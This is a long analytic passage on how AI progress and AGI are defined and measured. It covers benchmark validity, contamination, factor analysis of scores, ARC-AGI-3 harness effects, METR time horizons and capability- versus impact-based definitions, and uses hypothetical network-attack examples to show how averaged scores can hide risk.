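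The model takes over the network in three of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The record may also omit why the other seven failed. If the model refused to continue in four of them, the evaluators have learned something about its training from those four, but little about its ability.

Zero successes in ten attempts would be even easier to misread. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them will fail ten in a row about 60% of the time, yet an attacker who could run it a hundred times would almost certainly get in. A headline that the model "cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" would then be false even under the evaluators' own definition.

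Wallach and colleagues see a practical advantage in keeping the levels separate. The hospital manager can insist that the definition include ransom attacks without knowing how to build a simulated network. They think AI researchers often jump straight from the background concept to the instrument, which leaves many choices about meaning hidden in the code. Their example is mathematical reasoning. One well-known test of it starts from "problem-solving abilities" and another from what AI might contribute to mathematical research, so a model could reasonably do well on one and badly on the other.

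People also tend to draw conclusions that go well beyond what was measured. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that two sound studies do not automatically add up to a sound argument, because what one study measured may differ from what the next one starts from. For instance, sellers of AI legal research tools advertised them as free of invented material because of how the tools were built, but researchers who tested such tools found invented or false material in the answers to more than 17% of queries. Similarly, one study might show that a model can take over a practice network, and another that such takeovers cost hospitals millions. We could conclude from the two that the model would cost a hospital millions only if the hospital's network resembled the practice one and was equally undefended.

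### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Most published AI tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how carefully researchers design them. Of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024, their search found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 human experts then kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, an expert recorded how the researchers had defined, sampled, scored and defended their test.

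| What the researchers did | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Compared the results with a more realistic setting | 31% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16% |
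| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Even when researchers gave a definition, almost half the time (48%) it concerned something whose meaning experts dispute, such as harmlessness. In about one paper in eight, the researchers took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues explain why that matters using AIME, a mathematics exam for school students. The students may not use calculators, so the exam's writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models have more trouble with large numbers, so a good score on AIME won't predict how they do on problems with harder arithmetic.

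GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, does better than most tests. Its creators defined what they were testing, wrote new problems and repeated their runs. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable treating its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Scores have probably risen partly because models' training data included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. When researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them.

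Cronbach and Meehl described the same problem in schools. If coaching raises pupils' test scores without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of what it claims to measure. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to coach their models for tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts how OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, and then advertised its o3 model partly by citing its score. Until then, OpenAI and Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, had not disclosed the arrangement, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders therefore had to take the score on trust, though this does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

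Many benchmarks also become less useful over time for comparing the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which the best models' scores had become tightly clustered on 29. A small lead on such a benchmark may reflect only a lucky choice of wording.

The review by Bean and colleagues leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference, which are often the ones in the news. Its ratings also involved a good deal of judgement. On the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More importantly, the review covers what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and the quality of that explanation does not determine whether a test works.

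### What the scores reveal about the tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, therefore looked at the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety properties such as lack of bias. They labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers said it measured, ranked the models on each one, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models similarly, and should agree less with a knowledge benchmark than with each other. They dropped eight benchmarks from the main analysis, either because the best models barely beat the mid-ranked ones or because formatting problems had distorted the scores.

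The capability benchmarks passed half of this test. Those with the same label agreed with each other, but those with different labels often agreed just as well. Similarly, Desai and colleagues could predict a model's answers to individual questions about as well by assuming a single ability behind reasoning and knowledge as by assuming two, and only summarisation was distinct.

The safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Different benchmarks for bias, or for refusing harmful requests, often ranked models in unrelated or even reversed orders. The benchmarks may still be sound, since "bias" may cover several things that have little to do with each other, but a company can't support a general claim about bias with a single benchmark. The distinction between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones held up well. Models that scored high for the first tended to score low on benchmarks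 that penalise the second, as the designers of those benchmarks had expected.

The most worrying result concerns BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One of its questions mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, or it may have failed to notice that the text doesn't give the answer. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A company that does this could appear to reduce bias by building models that reason better.

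How a benchmark is scored can matter more than its subject. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did. The effect was strongest where another language model graded free-form answers. Once they separated those benchmarks from the rest, sharing a concept no longer predicted closer agreement.

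These results held for models released before and after October 2024. The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is harder to interpret. The benchmarks may fail to separate the two abilities, or the abilities may rise together in language models because newer and larger models are better at nearly everything. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for that general improvement.

### Is there one ability behind the scores, or several?

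In a primary school, the children with the biggest feet tend to be the best readers, but only because older children have bigger feet and also read better. Cronbach and Meehl had this kind of problem in mind when they wrote that a question in an intelligence test would be suspect if it correlated 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that researchers mistake size for ability when they apply psychologists' methods to language models. Psychologists often use factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities, called factors, that could explain why many test scores rise and fall together. Larger models do better on almost everything, as older schoolchildren do, so the main "ability" that factor analysis extracts is largely a stand-in for size. On a public leaderboard of open models,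 a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared, and it tracked the number of parameters.

Computer scientists use scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size. According to Kearns, these have the opposite weakness because they ignore measurement error, so the abilities derived from them partly reflect the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combined the methods in a model where size helps determine a language model's abilities, and those abilities determine its scores, with some error. His model fitted the leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor that stood in for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law method.

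When Kearns removed the effect of model size from each score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore accounted for a good part of the agreement between tests, but much of it remained and may well reflect several distinct abilities. His method requires each model's size, which companies mostly keep secret for their leading models.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He asked whether benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step computer tasks, which he calls economic benchmarks, measure anything that general tests miss. His data came from a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, and he fixed his hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis. The leaderboard had twelve suitable benchmarks, four of them economic, and 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. (The same model at two effort settings counts as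 two configurations.)

Zhu first applied a structural test of whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, and they did not. One general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and it rose with release date. After Zhu adjusted for date, the standard rule for counting factors still indicated only one.

He then ran a predictive test, hiding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven, once with a simple average and once with three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%, a small improvement but one that chance would not easily produce. So a single number missed some useful information, even though the structural test had found only one ability.

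Zhu's explanation is that one test is harder to pass than the other. With only 96 configurations, the structural test detects a second factor only if it is quite strong, whereas a slight improvement in prediction is enough to pass the other test. He concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should say which test it passed. That seems right, but his result only weakly supports the idea that economic benchmarks are special. Three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The advantage also depended on the statistical method, appearing with the linear methods, which fitted the data best, and reversing with methods based on decision trees.

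Zhu's predictive test is also narrower than predictive validity in the usual sense, because he predicted one benchmark from others on the same leaderboard. He leaves open whether a high score on any of them predicts good work in an office.

### Does a theory built for people apply to machines?

All of these methods come from the study of humans, and critics can reasonably doubt that they work for AI. An exam works for people partly because human abilities tend to go together in familiar ways. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can almost certainly also read a calendar and remember what a client said ten minutes ago, so examiners don't test those things. A language model might pass the same exam and fail at either. Its score would be accurate, but the usual conclusions about its other abilities would not follow.

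The strong correlations between AI tests do not remove this doubt, because they don't guarantee that benchmark scores also correlate with everyday abilities that nobody thought to test. Zhu found an average correlation of 0.79 between the benchmarks on his leaderboard, and he cites an earlier study of 591 models and twelve tests in which the average was 0.73.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, identify a second assumption that fails. The simplest theory of human testing treats a score as the sum of two things:

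score = true ability + random error

Because the errors are random, they cancel out if a person takes enough versions of the test. Language models also make errors that are not random. A model may get a question wrong whenever it has a certain wording, and right when somebody rephrases it. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms to the sum:

score = true ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

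Most benchmarks contain only one wording of each question. Running such a benchmark a thousand times would give a precise average that was still wrong, because the wording would have the same effect every time.

Evidence that is useful in testing people can be uninformative in testing language models. The time a person takes to answer a question gives some indication of how hard they found it, but a language model's response time may only reflect how busy the company's servers were. Jo and Wilson suggest that the amount of computing a model allocates to a question could become a better equivalent.

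They still want evaluators to use a theory of testing, but to state which one and adapt it, for example by testing several natural wordings of each question. In a related reply, Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving machines the competency tests designed for people, and recommend borrowing the process social scientists use to define a concept and check their instruments. That process does not require machine abilities to correlate as human ones do. In Cronbach and Meehl's method, a correlation is a prediction to check. If models that pass the bar exam do very badly with calendars, researchers have learned something about machines and can revise their network of predictions to fit.

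This is a good answer in principle, but it depends on somebody having built the network. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that even among psychologists, few follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to build one, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Reynolds discusses a recent proposal to build such networks for AI capabilities, but adds that even a good one would not show whether a result still holds once a company turns the model into a product.

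Evaluators can rely less on a theoretical network when they test narrow capabilities. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the behaviour in the test may be exactly what the tester cares about. If a model takes over a realistic, well-defended practice computer network, it has shown that it can take over networks like that one, whatever else it can do. The evaluators still have to argue that real networks are similar, but they need no theory of general intelligence to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because a model that fails with one set of instructions may succeed with another.

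## How can AI progress be defined by what systems can do?

Defining AI progress by capability requires choosing which tasks count, what to compare the results with, and how to run the tests. The best-known proposals differ widely in these choices. The most abstract covers every problem that a computer program could pose and doesn't mention humans. Others use puzzles, psychologists' tests or paid work, and compare machines with people.

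### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, also worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a mathematical definition of intelligence. They surveyed about 70 existing definitions and condensed them into the single statement that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that statement into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007).

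An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a numerical reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

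The formula adds up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
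- V(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets in the sum (Σ). Each extra bit of program halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.
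- Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next.

Nobody can calculate Υ for any agent, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest one for something would require running every shorter program and checking that none produces the same output. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that just need more time. Legg and Hutter accept this and compare their definition with the mathematical definition of randomness, which also can't be checked in full but is still the standard that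 practical tests approximate. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempted a practical version for real agents.

Other problems would remain even with unlimited computing power. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the score depends so heavily on the choice of reference computer that they call this kind of intelligence entirely subjective. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in them hardly affects its score.

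This is a serious flaw for anyone concerned with risk. Legg and Hutter note that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would score very low because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. They consider this correct, and for general intelligence it is. But a company's computer network takes far more bits to describe than chess does, so a machine that could break into any such network and do nothing else would have a universal intelligence close to zero.

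### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill alone is a mistake. Someone who plays chess well must have learned it, so we can infer that they are good at learning. We can't infer this about a chess program, because its developers may have supplied the skill through programming or millions of practice games, which Chollet calls "buying" skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much it practised and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled at unfamiliar tasks is more intelligent by this definition.

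To test this, Chollet wrote a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles require only the kind of knowledge that infants seem to have, such as that objects persist and that one thing can be inside another. For five years they were hard for AI but easy for people, who took about 30 seconds per puzzle.

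By 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation behind the tests, believed that developers' training data covered the first two versions so densely that models hardly needed to adapt. Google's Gemini 3, for example, correctly named the colour that the tests assign to each number, although its instructions mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), therefore uses small, unfamiliar video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made these different from the public ones.

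The score for each level compares the number of moves the AI makes with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

An AI that takes 20 moves where people take 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels have more weight, and beating the human baseline adds very little. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, which is what ARC Prize means when it describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. A typical person may not be able to finish them all.

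When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software around a model in a test that gives it tools and memory and passes it the tasks. In the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

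| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. The Provider Adapter harness contained no hints about the games. It only stopped Astra from losing its train of thought, and a person who forgot everything but a few notes after each move would do worse too. But researchers had built some earlier harnesses around particular games. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another, so the researchers probably supplied much of the skill.

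Astra's score on the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while its higher score is a better guide to what it can do for someone with access to OpenAI's features, and so to the risk. Anyone who quotes either score should name the harness.

With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was less cost-efficient than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they finished.

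ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not say that Astra has reached this, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. This is reasonable, and the foundation had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But the definition is therefore much broader than any test ARC Prize has built for it. The foundation describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new tests as AI improves. Its tests are therefore useful for finding what AI still can't do, but poorly suited to deciding when AGI has arrived.

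### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind rate AI systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they compare a system's English writing only with that of people fluent in English. Generality is either narrow, meaning a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, meaning a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The paper's examples date from September 2023.

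| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
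| 5. Superhuman | Better than everybody | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

To be rated at a given level, a general system has to perform at that level on most mental tasks. ChatGPT was competent at writing short essays in 2023, but Morris and colleagues rated it only as emerging because it was worse at most other tasks. They think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most earlier definitions meant by AGI.

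Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully independent agent. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose how much independence to give. The same model poses less risk when it suggests commands to an engineer than when it runs them itself overnight.

Morris and colleagues don't provide a test for placing a system in the grid. They leave open which tasks to include and what share of them a system has to pass, though they expect the share to be very high. Two laboratories could therefore give the same model different levels without either making a mistake.

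The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the split between narrow and general AI, and their own scheme for describing AI agents grades generality in steps. A model might be able to write software, find flaws in it and run a network, but know nothing about medicine or law. If the only categories were narrow and general, it would be classed as narrow, along with Grammarly, because it can't do most mental tasks, even though its range is much wider than a chess program's.

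In 2026 Google DeepMind partly filled in the missing tasks with a list of ten mental abilities: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, problem solving and social cognition. The company proposed testing each ability separately and comparing models with a broad sample of adults, which would give each model a profile rather than a single level.

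### Ten abilities from human psychology

The definition based on "a well-educated adult", which Marcus and more than thirty others signed, comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper scores AI systems on ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to a century of results from tests of people. Each ability is worth 10% of an "AGI score", and 100% means AGI.

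| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

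Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, meaning that neither could retain what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this by giving the model huge amounts of text to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can create an illusion of generality.

The framework describes tasks and gives examples rather than setting a fixed benchmark, and anybody can test a model with the best methods available and publish a score. This makes it harder for companies to train on the test, but the result depends on who does the grading. In August 2026 the project's website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Hendrycks and colleagues have not said how their definition rates any of that year's models.

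*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several families of AGI definitions and rates this one highly for naming the people it compares machines with and for building on established tests. It also finds the definition ambiguous about whether a model must act on its own initiative or can simply respond to prompts.

The ten categories come from human test results and may not fit machines, since Desai and colleagues could not separate knowledge from reasoning in models' benchmark scores. The categories may still be a useful checklist for comparing a machine with a person.

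### Why an average can hide a danger

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the way Hendrycks and colleagues add up their scores, because excellent results in one area can hide a complete lack of ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the score for each area as well as the total.

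An average score is even less informative about risk. Suppose we give two systems the same six tests, three of which are the steps of an attack on a company's network. Each figure is the share of attempts that succeed.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 95% | 50% |
| Translation | 95% | 40% |
| Judging music | 90% | 0% |
| Finding a flaw in the company's software | 55% | 90% |
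| Writing a program that exploits the flaw | 25% | 90% |
| Taking over the rest of the network undetected | 0% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

The attack succeeds only if all three steps succeed. If the steps are independent, System B succeeds about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). System A never succeeds, because it always fails at the last step.

One remedy is to replace the ordinary average with one that gives more weight to low scores, such as the geometric mean. It multiplies the six scores together and takes the sixth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. That is a sensible way to measure generality, but here it gives both systems 0%. System B gets 0% because it scored zero on judging music, even though it can take over a company's network.

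If an update raised System A's success rate on the last step from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by only five points, to 65%, but its chance of completing the attack would rise from zero to about 4%, or one attempt in 24. Someone who tracked only the average would mistake this for an ordinary update.

Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognise that their score isn't meant for this purpose. They define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Two of these, neither of which needs musical ability, are "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.

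### Definitions based on work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's game with an "employment test". Machines would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress would be measured by the share of those jobs they could do acceptably. A job is a demanding test because it combines many abilities and somebody already pays for the result. There is also no upper limit on how well a job can be done.

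The definition in OpenAI's charter is similar to Nilsson's, but it requires machines to outperform people rather than just do acceptable work, and it covers only "most" economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues worry that measuring economic value means waiting for people to deploy a system, even though law or custom may keep it from doing work it is capable of. They describe a test from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. The test has a clear pass mark, but an AI could meet it by luck or fraud.

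In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of remote work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls while receiving feedback. The candidate, a machine or a skilled person, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the skilled person would. Despite the test's name, the machine doesn't have to seem human. Because the judge chooses the job, developers can't prepare for a known set of questions, but the result would also depend heavily on that choice.

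Two tests from late 2025 show how much the definition of "work" matters. OpenAI's GDPval uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or producing an engineering drawing. Experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When the test launched in September, they judged the best model's work to be as good or better just under half the time, and by December OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and game design. The AI succeeds on a project if a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index launched in October, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

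Models have improved since, so neither launch figure describes today's AI. The gap between the figures is still informative because the two tests were released about a month apart. In GDPval, the model gets a clear brief and the necessary files, and has to produce one product. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which can take days, involve unusual file formats and fail because of one broken part. Someone who defined AGI as doing half of all professional work as well as a professional could have argued in 2025 that AI was almost there by citing GDPval, or that it had hardly begun by citing the Remote Labor Index.

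### METR's time horizon

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the successful times using the geometric mean. It then runs each model six times on every task and checks for cheating.

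The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. Using the logarithm means that going from one minute to two counts as much as going from one hour to two. One can write the curve as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon and b determines how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 ÷ 2. METR finds the values of h and b that best fit the model's successes and failures, then reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

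For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR found a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. These values imply that b is about 0.8, so on the curve GPT-5 has roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. Extending the curve to shorter tasks would put its 99% time horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% values because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

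A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs but may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. But among tasks in METR's data that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would have helped only with the last group.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. This trend has made the time horizon popular with forecasters, because the measure puts models from different years on one scale with a familiar unit.

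The scale is now unreliable for the most capable models. METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January and re-estimated 14 models, mostly with similar results. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate its limit. The estimate then depends more on the statistical method, and correcting one mistake in the method lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR (2026). In August, METR's page still gave no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. We can safely say only that METR's existing tasks are too short to measure the strongest models of late 2026.

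METR also cautions that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so a "two-hour task" might take an experienced employee much less time. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer standards. Models do worse on messier tasks. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons.

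### Does the human yardstick bring imitation back in?

Apart from universal intelligence, every definition here compares machines with people. ARC-AGI-3 counts human moves, *Levels of AGI* uses percentiles of skilled adults, Hendrycks and colleagues use psychologists' tests, and METR uses human working hours. None requires a machine to pass as human, but they can still reward likeness to humans in less obvious ways.

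The choice of tasks can tie a definition of AI progress to likeness to humans. The speed tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose include drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds, and their hearing tests include keeping a musical beat and speaking in a natural voice. An AI that can't do these things is less like a person, but it is hard to see how it would be less useful to a chemist or less dangerous in the hands of a terrorist.

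METR also uses human performance to measure difficulty. It assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, which is true on average for the tasks it uses. But people are slow at some tasks, such as reading 10,000 pages, for reasons that don't apply to machines. METR partly deals with this by leaving out long tasks that are really many short ones.

Like an imitation test, a comparison with human performance can fail to show how far a machine exceeds it. *Levels of AGI* classes a model as "superhuman" whether it finds flaws ten times or a thousand times faster than the best expert, and an AGI score cannot go above 100%.

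Chollet nevertheless argues that measuring intelligence requires a human frame of reference. He disagrees with Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale, because any measure has to be tied to some range of tasks, and for now we can only meaningfully study the tasks that matter to people. Even a perfect calculation of universal intelligence would mostly concern toy environments that nobody cares about.

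Another, more practical argument for comparing machines with people is that it shows when machines can replace them. An employer needs to know whether a model can do the bookkeeper's job, not how it ranks among all possible agents. The same comparison matters for some crimes. Few people can design a pathogen or break into a power company, and most who can don't want to. A criminal who wants to do either has to find one of these specialists and persuade or pay them to help. Once a model performs as well as the specialist, the criminal no longer needs that help. Comparing the model with human experts is the most direct way to find out whether it has reached that level.

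Comparing AI with humans can still mislead if people treat the human level as the point where danger begins. A model half as good as a professional hacker could do more damage than the professional if somebody ran 10,000 copies of it at once. If a model takes over a hospital's network, patients are in the same danger whether an expert would have needed a day or a year to do it.

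## How can AI progress be defined by its effects on the world?

Impact-based definitions measure AI progress by how much AI changes the world rather than by how it compares with people. The best-known example is transformative AI, a term Holden Karnofsky introduced when the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding what to do about advanced AI. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined it roughly as AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

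Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do everything that human scientists do, without their help, to develop another technology, and people come to see that technology as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do, without help and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or earned more than half of the world's wages.
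- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The condition about jobs is based on capability, so a system could meet it without being released or causing anyone to lose or change jobs. The condition about surveillance and weapons depends entirely on effects, and the one about science requires both an ability and a later judgment about what that ability led to. Karnofsky admits that the detailed definition is still far from precise, and that AI could meet it without causing a transition as large as the industrial revolution.

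Neither definition mentions consciousness, emotions or likeness to humans. Open Philanthropy chooses causes partly by how many people they affect and how deeply, and Karnofsky set aside debates that are irrelevant to this.

Under a definition based on effects, AI with few human abilities could qualify as transformative. In one of Karnofsky's examples, AI reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. In another, AI greatly reduces the labour needed to interpret surveillance data, though whether that would count depends on the consequences. Neither system would need to hold a conversation or understand a joke. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because their benefits and risks could differ from those of a superintelligence. Transformative AI may also arrive sooner if developers can build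 it without reproducing most of what human brains do.

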